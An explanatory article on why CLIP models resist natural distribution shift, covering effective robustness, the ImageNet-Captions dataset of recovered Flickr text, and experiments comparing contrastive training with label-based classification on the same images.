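# Why CLIP is robust to distribution shift: the ImageNet-Captions experiments on training data, loss and language

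## CLIP's robustness and how it is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training image classifiers on pictures paired with text from the internet. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, with a family of models trained on 400 million such pairs. Until then, most image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. The standard collection was ImageNet, whose 2012 competition edition has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do well on new photographs gathered in the same way, but much worse on pictures that come from another source, show objects from unusual angles or are drawings. Researchers call such changes natural distribution shifts because they arise in real data, not from computed noise or a deliberate attack. OpenAI's CLIP models lose far less accuracy under these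 shifts than ImageNet classifiers do.

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, so its robustness could have several causes. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate them in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the text that originally accompanied 463,622 ImageNet pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, then trained CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. They concluded that the choice of training images accounts for nearly all of the robustness. Their argument depends on the details of CLIP's training and on one measure of robustness.

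### Training on pairs and training on labels

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ image–text pairs. Write $u_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th image and $v_i$ for the vector of its text, both scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is large when image $i$ and text $j$ point in similar directions. A batch yields $N^2$ of these similarities, and only $N$ of them belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss is

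$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$, out of all the images. The loss is symmetric because it averages the two directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Lowering the loss makes matching pairs more similar and other pairs less similar. In OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, the task is to pick the text that belongs to an image from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets.

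Classification training has no text encoder. The image encoder produces a vector $h_i$, and a final layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each of $C$ classes. If image $i$ has the label $y_i$, the softmax cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{w_{y_i}\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{w_c\cdot h_i}}$$

(leaving out the constant usually added for each class). The formula is much like the first half of the contrastive loss, since both train the model to pick the right answer from a list. In classification the list is fixed, and the vectors $w_c$ are free parameters with no connection to the class names. In CLIP-style training the list consists of the texts in the batch, and a network computes their vectors from the texts themselves.

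That last property allows zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into classes without training on labelled examples of the task. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {label}", which gives "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" for the classes dog and cat. The text encoder turns these sentences into vectors, and each picture goes to the class whose vector is closest to its own. The text vectors replace the weights $w_c$ in the final layer of a classifier. OpenAI reported that CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on.

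### Five shifted test sets

Fang and colleagues measured robustness on five test sets whose classes are also ImageNet classes:

- ImageNetV2 is a reproduction of the original ImageNet test set, and small changes in the crowdsourcing process produce the shift.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
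- ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds, in random rotations and from random viewpoints, which its makers obtained by crowdsourcing. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains unmodified pictures of 200 classes from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites. Its makers kept only the pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) noted in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people classify ImageNetV2's pictures about as accurately as those of the original test set. Harder pictures or worse labels therefore don't explain the drop in models' accuracy on ImageNetV2, though they might explain a drop on other sets of this kind.

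ImageNet-A behaves differently from the other test sets because of how its makers filtered it. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it (0.5% for 200 classes). Above that level, each further point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A plot of one accuracy against the other therefore bends sharply at the ResNet-50, and a single straight line cannot describe it. For this reason, Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their plots.

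### Effective robustness

Ranking models by their accuracy on a shifted test set mixes robustness with general accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Comparing the drops directly is also imperfect, because the usual drop changes with a model's accuracy.

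Their solution was to establish what loss is usual. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on most of the naturally shifted test sets very well. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the baseline, a function that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted set from its ImageNet accuracy. Each shifted set has its own baseline. Taori and colleagues fit it only to their 78 standard models, which were trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set alone, without any technique meant to increase robustness. They convert both accuracies to the logit scale, on which an accuracy $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fit a straight line, and convert the prediction back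 into a percentage. Where the shifted set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, they compute ImageNet accuracy on those classes alone.

The conversion matters because accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages can hold only over a limited range. The logit scale stretches both ends, so a step from 95% to 96% covers nearly six times the distance of a step from 50% to 51%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the closely related probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Across 219 models, its straight line from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 had an $R^2$ of 0.996, meaning that it explained almost all of the variation between models.

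Ordinary models with an ImageNet accuracy of about 75% lose some 12 points on ImageNetV2, so the baseline is $\beta(75) = 63$. OpenAI's CLIP, starting from the same ImageNet accuracy, loses about 6 points and reaches 69%, so its effective robustness is $69 - 63 = 6$ points. An ordinary model on the line has an effective robustness of zero although it loses 12 points. A model that lost nothing would score 12, so CLIP avoids about half of the usual drop on this test set.

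A model with high effective robustness $\rho$ is not necessarily useful, because a training technique can increase $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues observed this on a test set of video frames, where models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without the technique. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy the technique produces on the shifted test set.

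The measure also depends on ordinary models falling on a line, and Miller and colleagues found exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that more accurate models do worse after the shift. For ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the line holds well among models trained on ImageNet. There is a separate dispute about whether it is a fair standard for models trained on other pictures, since ImageNet is itself a shifted test for them.

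### The gains that CLIP showed

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) provided the original evidence in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They tested zero-shot CLIP on seven shifted datasets, the five above and two sets of video frames. Every CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, and CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. The clearest comparison, also in OpenAI's announcement, is between a CLIP model and a ResNet-101 (a deeper relative of the ResNet-50) with the same ImageNet accuracy.

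| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet (%) | OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The last column compares CLIP with a single network rather than the fitted baseline. This makes almost no difference on ImageNetV2, where the two plain ResNet-101 models in Taori and colleagues' collection lie within 0.1 point of that baseline. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R does not show that it recognises paintings better than photographs. The difference on ImageNet-A is the largest but probably the least informative, because the mistakes of a network very similar to ResNet-101 define that test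 set, and a ResNet-101 is therefore almost certain to score near zero.

Even the smallest gain in the table was large compared with earlier results. Among accurate models, the highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues had found on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. The explicit robustness techniques used in 86 of their models gave little or no benefit on most natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, and it didn't help every model. On ImageNet-R, models trained on more data had already reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, though Taori and colleagues warned that the extra training images might include paintings and drawings.

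Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP after adapting it to ImageNet. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its outputs (a linear probe), using the full ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy improved on ImageNetV2 but fell on the other four shifted sets in the table. The loss was smallest on ImageNet-A (1.9 points) and ImageNet-Sketch (2.8 points), and larger on ObjectNet (3.8 points) and ImageNet-R (4.7 points). CLIP lost most of its effective robustness. Training on less ImageNet data reduced robustness by less. With 16 labelled images per class, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was still less robust. Since the encoder was the same throughout, robustness evidently depends on how the final classifier is obtained as well as on the encoder.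 Radford and colleagues said they had no confident explanation.

The overlap that Radford and colleagues found between CLIP's 400 million training pictures and the test pictures is far too small to explain a difference of 40 points. They searched for duplicates across 35 evaluation datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 point, and the largest gain they detected was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird photographs. None of ObjectNet's pictures can be in the training set, because they are newer than it. Radford and colleagues could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among the 400 million pictures.

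### Five candidate causes, and the case against size

Radford and colleagues had already found that the architecture and size of the network do not affect CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues took the remaining differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier as five candidate causes:

1. The size of the training set: 400 million images against 1.2 million.
2. The training distribution, meaning the kinds of images in the training set and their proportions. CLIP's come from all over the web, while ImageNet's were collected for a fixed list of classes.
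3. Language during training, since CLIP learns from free text and the ordinary classifier from class labels.
4. Language at test time, since CLIP classifies by comparing pictures with sentences, or prompts, that contain the class names.
5. The contrastive loss, in place of cross-entropy.

Radford and colleagues' own results lent some support to more than one of these explanations. Average effective robustness rose by 5 points when they built a separate zero-shot classifier for each test set from that set's class names, although a few datasets supplied most of the increase. This suggests that language at test time plays a role. The results on handwritten digits point instead to the training distribution. Zero-shot CLIP reaches only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of such digits, which is worse than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels, and a search of CLIP's training set found almost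 no pictures resembling them. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of neural networks, and avoids the problem through training data so varied that most test pictures are "effectively in-distribution".

Fang and colleagues ruled out the first candidate, training set size, using earlier experiments that shrank a training set at random. A random subset has the same mix of images as the whole, so only the size changes. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the last of which leaves roughly 40,000 images. Accuracy fell with every cut, but on ImageNetV2 the models stayed on the baseline, so their effective robustness did not change. Reducing the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125 gave the same result. Miller and colleagues ran a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten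 classes, using between 1% and 80% of the training images. All the models fell on the same line as those trained on the full set, and the pattern held on several other datasets, including satellite photographs.

Training on more images of the same kind therefore moves a model along the line, towards higher accuracy on both tests, but not above it. CLIP lies above the line, so by this reasoning the number of its training images cannot explain its position. Fang and colleagues accept that the size of the training set still matters for CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

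The inference is reasonable, but it extrapolates far beyond the data. The subsets range from about 40,000 to 1.2 million images, and the conclusion concerns a training set more than 300 times larger than the largest of them. Taori and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They noted that more data might begin to increase robustness only once accuracy on the original test is nearly saturated, and none of their subsets came near that stage. They also measured the effect of subsampling ImageNet using only ImageNetV2, the test set on which CLIP's advantage is smallest.

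Some evidence comes from a much larger training set. Taori and colleagues' collection included a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.23 points. So training on hundreds of millions of images is not enough to make a model robust. But this comparison also has a weakness. Almost all the models in the collection had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and Radford and colleagues' linear probe shows that learning from ImageNet can remove most of a model's effective robustness. The evidence that dataset size does not explain robustness is strong for training sets up to the size of ImageNet, but extending that conclusion to training sets as large as CLIP's remains an extrapolation.

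## How the original captions of ImageNet images were recovered

Setting training set size aside leaves four candidate causes. OpenAI's CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in all four, so comparing them directly cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the pictures that came with it. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same pictures, which requires a class label and a text for every picture. ImageNet has labels that people checked, but its 2012 release contains no titles, descriptions or other information about where the pictures came from. The large image–text collections from the web lack checked labels.

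Fang and colleagues set four requirements for a dataset that would fill this gap, and found that no existing dataset met them all:

1. Every image has both natural-language text and a conventional class label.
2. The text comes from the original source of the image, not from a template or a captioning model.
3. The dataset is closely related to a well-studied benchmark such as ImageNet, so that good baselines and training methods already exist.
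4. It is large enough to train modern neural networks.

Because of the first requirement, the pictures can't explain any difference between the two models. The difference could come from either the loss or the text, since the model trained with the contrastive loss also learns from different text. Fang and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that the difference must come from the loss alone. Finding no difference is easier to interpret, since it means that language and loss together add nothing, unless one cancels the other.

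The second requirement keeps the text realistic. A template such as "a photo of a dog" adds no information to the label "dog", and a captioning model would add whatever it had learned from its own training images. OpenAI trained CLIP on text that people had written for their own purposes, so a test of language supervision needs the same kind of text.

### From web addresses to captions

The original captions could be recovered because much of ImageNet came from Flickr. The fall 2011 release of the full ImageNet collection lists a web address and a class for every image. Flickr's API returns the text that accompanies a photo when given the photo's identifier.

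Fang and colleagues started with the 14,197,122 image addresses in the 2011 ImageNet release. They kept those that pointed to Flickr and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes in the 2012 competition, which left 642,147 images. These cover 999 classes, because no "teddy bear" images remained.

A picture on the 2011 list may not be in the 2012 training set, even if its class is. Fang and colleagues therefore used image de-duplication software to find the pictures that appear in both, and kept only those. This ensures that each caption in the experiments belongs to a picture that ordinary ImageNet classifiers also train on.

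They then removed offensive text in three passes:

- A word list of 835 expressions caught most of it. Eighteen of these, including "screw", "organ" and "pot", could appear in harmless captions of ImageNet classes, so Fang and colleagues set those captions aside. They automatically excluded captions with any of the other 817 expressions, about 14,000 in all.
- A profanity detector, trained on 200,000 examples that people had labelled, removed another 482.
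- Finally, they read the captions they had set aside and removed 114.

The filter removed 14,322 images, about 3% of the data. By subtraction, the comparison with the 2012 training set must have removed about 164,000. The final dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images with their labels and text, about 36% of the ImageNet training set.

### What the text contains

A Flickr photo can have a title, a description and tags, which are short keywords that users attach. Fang and colleagues make each caption by joining whichever of these fields the photo has into a single string. The captions are in 127 languages, with about 90% in English, 1.2% in Chinese and 0.8% in Spanish. The median length is 17 words. Only 3.6% of captions have 100 words or more, but the longest has 4,924.

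To check the quality of the text, Fang and colleagues counted how often it contains the name of the image's class. The name appears in 51.6% of titles, 28.9% of descriptions and 73.8% of tag lists. It appears in at least one of the three for 93.8% of the images and is missing from all three for about 28,000. Fang and colleagues conclude that most captions are suitable for training. The count is a rough measure because a caption can mention an object in passing, or describe it well under another name.

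Two of their sample images show how differently text and labels can describe the same picture:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet label | drake | rocking chair |
| Title | Reflected Duck | Silent Rocker |
| Description | (none) | Mose's mother has left the building (and ten more words) |
| Tags | lake, water, bird (and six more) | rockingchair, rock, chair (and two more) |

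In classification training, the first image is labeled only "drake", which means a male duck. The visible text is less specific about the animal, with only "duck" and "bird", but it adds information that the label lacks. Because "bird" also occurs in captions of other species, a CLIP-style model can learn what these pictures have in common. The words "lake" and "water" describe the setting, which can mislead the model if it associates ducks with water so strongly that it fails to recognize a duck on grass.

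In the second image, the title is a pun and the description is a joke, so a model could learn little about furniture from either. The tags contain most of the useful information, although "rock" is misleading, and the label is a much cleaner signal than the text.

Other captions contain almost nothing of use. In *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a pepper whose only tag is "25+faves" and whose description is "larger?". But their experiment suggests that tags usually contain a good deal of information besides the class name. They grouped 103 ImageNet classes into 86 broader categories, replaced the category name in the text with a placeholder, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose the category from the tags alone. With three labelled examples per category, it was right for 69.8% of 2,500 images,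 where guessing would give about 1%. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, reached 90.1% from the pictures without any examples.

The 69.8% probably overstates what a CLIP-style model could extract from ImageNet-Captions. Chen and colleagues used only images with all three fields and English text. GPT-4 had also already learned in training which words go together, while a text encoder that starts from random weights has to learn this from the captions.

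### Which parts of the text help

Fang and colleagues trained CLIP-style models with a ResNet-50-based image encoder on several versions of the captions. They also tried filtering out non-English text, as OpenAI had done for some of its data. They excluded images with empty captions from each version, so the versions differ slightly in size even without the language filter.

| Text in the caption | Images, all languages | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Images, English only | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
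|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 459,000 | 26.2 | 197,000 | 15.7 |
| Title and description | 461,000 | 27.8 | 312,000 | 21.9 |
| Title, description and tags | 464,000 | 31.5 | 367,000 | 26.5 |

Without the filter, adding the description raised accuracy by 1.6 points, and adding the tags raised it by another 3.7. The number of images hardly changed, so the improvement must come from the text. The larger gain from tags fits the earlier count, in which tags named the class far more often than descriptions did. However, no version used tags alone, so the table doesn't show how much the titles and descriptions contribute once the tags are present. Only accuracy improved, and none of these models comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

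The English filter lowered accuracy in every version. The drop was largest for titles, because the filter discarded more than half of them. About 90% of the full captions are in English, so many of the discarded titles were probably also in English but too short for the software to identify as English.

Another experiment by Fang and colleagues helps explain the drop in accuracy. They trained on smaller, class-balanced subsets of the full captions, chosen without regard to language. Training on 80% of the data gave an ImageNet accuracy of 27.1%, while the English filter, which kept 79% of the data, gave 26.5%. Filtering by language was thus no better than discarding a fifth of the images regardless of language, and any benefit from cleaner text was too small to make up for the lost data.

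*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also varied the number of fields in ImageNet-Captions and confirmed that accuracy rose as the text became more descriptive. With more descriptive text, the models' accuracy on a class also depended less on how many training images that class had. Wen and colleagues call this robustness, meaning robustness to unequal class sizes rather than to distribution shift. With the least descriptive captions, the results were close to those of models trained on templates containing only the class name.

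### Web text, but ImageNet pictures

The text in ImageNet-Captions is fairly similar to CLIP's training text because it is real web text, with jokes, spelling mistakes, foreign languages and irrelevant remarks. The images are not a comparable sample of the web, because ImageNet's makers collected them through image searches for a fixed list of classes and then had people accept or reject each candidate.

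In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) used the recovered captions to examine how much this selection mattered. They measured how closely each caption matches the name and dictionary definition of the image's class. Most captions match well, but a substantial minority fit, on average, at least 5% of the other classes better than their own. A search of the text alone would probably not have placed these pictures in the right class, so the pictures themselves must have influenced the selection.

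In a second test, Shirali and Hardt searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image–text pairs from the web, for the text most similar to each ImageNet caption and took the picture paired with it. If text determined what the pictures look like, the new set should have resembled ImageNet. The new pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that the recovered text may be missing some of what was on Flickr when ImageNet was built, and that many captions had no close match in LAION-400M. The results of both tests are nevertheless consistent with what is known about how ImageNet was built.

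The restored captions still describe only ImageNet's pictures, which are less varied than those on the web. This is an advantage for a matched comparison, but a finding that language adds no robustness there would not necessarily apply to more varied pictures. Words such as "sketch" or "painting" can teach a model about style only if the training set contains sketches and paintings, so language has little chance to help in this way when a dataset has few of them.

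The number of images per class is also uneven. ImageNet has roughly the same number for every class, so a random selection of 36% would leave about 460 in each. Chen and colleagues counted between 7 and 961 per class in ImageNet-Captions. According to *The Benefits of Balance* (2024), the 250 most frequent classes contain 174,594 images, so a quarter of the classes account for 38% of the dataset. Wen and colleagues found this imbalance milder than in image–text collections taken directly from the web, and found that unequal class sizes bias the predictions of ordinary classifiers more than those of CLIP-style models. The uneven counts may therefore put the classifier at a slight disadvantage even when both models are trained on the same ImageNet-Captions images.

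The dataset meets the fourth requirement, size, only modestly. OpenAI trained CLIP on more than 800 times as many pairs, and even the best caption version in the table yields less than half the ImageNet accuracy of the OpenAI model compared earlier with a ResNet-101. Robustness tests on ImageNet-Captions therefore involve much less accurate models.

Fang and colleagues released ImageNet-Captions through a public code repository, and other groups have since used it. *The Benefits of Balance* includes the exact images and captions from its experiments in a code supplement, so part of the text is also available there. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses ImageNet-Captions as one of three base datasets, again with title, tags and description combined.

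## Contrastive and classification training on the same images

Fang and colleagues used ImageNet-Captions to train the same image encoder on the same images in two ways, contrastively with the Flickr text and as an ordinary classifier with the ImageNet labels. Apart from a small advantage on ObjectNet, the contrastive models do no better on the shifted test sets than classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. They should do better if the contrastive loss or the language makes CLIP robust.

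### The two training procedures

Both kinds of model use the slightly modified ResNet-50 that serves as the image encoder in OpenAI's ResNet-based CLIP. In contrastive training, the image encoder and a text encoder start from random weights and learn together from images and captions that combine title, description and tags. For classification, Fang and colleagues replace the text encoder with a linear layer.

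Both kinds of model are also trained on random crops that keep at least 90% of each picture, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Wen and colleagues, who adopted the same preprocessing, note that it alters pictures much less than classifier training usually does. Almost every other training setting differs between the two kinds of model.

| Setting | Contrastive training | Classification training |
|---|---|---|
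| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD with Nesterov momentum |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 500 warm-up steps, then cosine decay | multiplied by 0.1 at epochs 30, 50 and 70 |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 32 | 90 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 256 |

The optimiser turns each batch's errors into changes to the network's weights. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) applies one learning rate to all weights, while AdamW adapts the step size for each weight. On the full dataset, these settings give about 14,500 weight updates for the contrastive model and 163,000 for the classifier.

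Fang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on class-balanced subsets of the data. They presumably took the same share of every class, because class sizes in ImageNet-Captions vary too much for a subset with 80% of the images to contain equal numbers from each class. Training on these subsets produced models with a range of ImageNet accuracies, so they could compare a contrastive model with a classifier of similar accuracy.

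### Results on subsets of increasing size

The contrastive models gave these results (accuracy in %):

| Share of ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.8 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 14.7 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 18.9 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
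| 70% | 24.9 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 27.1 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

The classifiers, trained on labels, gave these:

| Share of ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
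| 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 46.1 | 37.4 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| 100%, stronger augmentation | 54.3 | 45.0 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 18.7 | 3.5 |
| 100%, ResNet-18 | 40.5 | 32.3 | 19.1 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 2.4 |

"Stronger augmentation" means random crops that vary more in size, plus random mirror images. The ResNet-18 is a smaller network with 18 layers.

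Labels are a much more efficient training signal than captions for this task. The contrastive model reaches 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on all the data, and a classifier reaches the same accuracy with only about 35% of it.

The classifier trained on all the data is about twice as accurate as the contrastive model on ImageNet-R, but it is also 17 points more accurate on ImageNet. A fair comparison therefore needs models with equal ImageNet accuracy.

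ImageNet-A adds almost no evidence to this comparison because all 16 models score between 1.7% and 3.8% on it, while their ImageNet accuracy ranges from 10.8% to 54.3%. Such uniformly low scores are expected for models weaker than a fully trained ResNet-50.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

Fang and colleagues compare the two series in plots and conclude that they follow roughly the same linear trends. Their tables also allow a numerical comparison, which the paper does not include. The full-data contrastive model's ImageNet accuracy of 31.5% lies between those of the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the data, at

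$$\lambda = \frac{31.5-29.3}{33.8-29.3} \approx 0.49$$

of the distance from the first to the second. Taking the point 49% of the way between their scores on each shifted set gives an estimate for a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Contrastive model (%) | Classifier at the same ImageNet accuracy, estimated (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
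| ImageNetV2 | 24.0 | 25.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9 | 11.9 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7 | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 6.9 | +2.2 |

The contrastive model is slightly worse on three sets and better on ObjectNet. Its average over the four is 0.4 points lower. Interpolating on the logit scale changes each estimate by at most 0.1 point.

The contrastive model trained on 60% of the data and the classifier trained on 20% can be compared with hardly any interpolation, because they score 23.0% and 22.8% on ImageNet. The contrastive model is again lower on ImageNetV2 (17.6% against 18.4%), ImageNet-R (8.0% against 8.3%) and ImageNet-Sketch (1.6% against 2.2%), and higher on ObjectNet (6.6% against 4.4%).

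The smallest contrastive model is less accurate than any of the classifiers, so the calculation can be done only for the other six. All six score lower than the classifiers on ImageNetV2, by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and on ImageNet-Sketch, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but higher on ObjectNet, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. On ImageNet-R, the differences range from −1.0 to +0.4 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern, although the six models are not independent because their training sets overlap.

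These differences are small compared with those between ordinary classifiers. The ResNet-18 in the second table was trained on the same images and labels as the larger classifiers. At the same ImageNet accuracy as a larger classifier (again by interpolation), it scores 2.8 points higher on ImageNet-R, 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.0 on ObjectNet. Changing the network therefore affects the ObjectNet score about as much as changing both from labels to captions and from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss.

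The ObjectNet result may also depend on which classes the models recognise. The appendix gives ImageNet accuracy over all 1,000 classes, but ObjectNet shares only 113 of them, and two models with equal overall accuracy can differ on those 113. Wen and colleagues found that, on ImageNet-Captions, the rank correlation between a class's number of training images and how often the model predicted it was 0.57 for a classifier and only 0.08 for a CLIP-style model. The two kinds of model therefore spread their mistakes differently over the classes, which could raise or lower their accuracy on the shared ones.

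### Class names in place of captions

The comparison so far changes the loss, the text and the method for classifying test images all at once, so a harmful effect of one could hide a helpful effect of another.

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the text, Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template containing the class name, such as "a photo of a drake". The model still has a text encoder and a contrastive loss, but the text contains no more information than the label.

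Template training is closer to classification than it may seem. Suppose all images of a class have the same sentence, and write $t_c$ for its vector and $n_c$ for the number of images of class $c$ in the batch. The half of the contrastive loss that picks the text for image $i$, whose class is $y_i$, then becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{c} n_c\, e^{u_i\cdot t_c/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the classes in the batch. This is a softmax cross-entropy loss with three changes: the class vectors come from a text encoder, classes missing from the batch drop out, and each remaining class counts as often as it occurs. According to Wen and colleagues, a batch of 1,024 images from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 of the classes.

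The factor $n_c$ makes a common class a stronger competitor during training than at test time, when every class name counts once. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to learn a general preference for common classes. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that template-trained models also favour common classes much less than ordinary classifiers do. They attribute this to the changing list of classes, and they reproduced much of the effect in an ordinary classifier by training it on a random selection of classes at each step.

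The template runs on ImageNet-Captions gave these results, with the classifier for comparison (accuracy in %):

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Contrastive, template followed by caption | 34.7 | 27.1 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Contrastive, template only | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
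| Classification | 48.7 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, template only, stronger augmentation | 59.0 | 47.6 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Classification, stronger augmentation | 54.2 | 45.0 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.7 |

(The classifier's scores differ by up to 0.2 points from those in the earlier table because the paper gives slightly different figures in two places.)

Replacing the captions with templates raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 points, to slightly above the classifier's. The captions, not the contrastive loss, therefore make the caption-trained models inaccurate, partly because captions are noisy and partly because they differ from the class names used at test time. Putting a template in front of each caption recovered only 3.2 of the 19 points. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra information in the captions hurts ImageNet accuracy.

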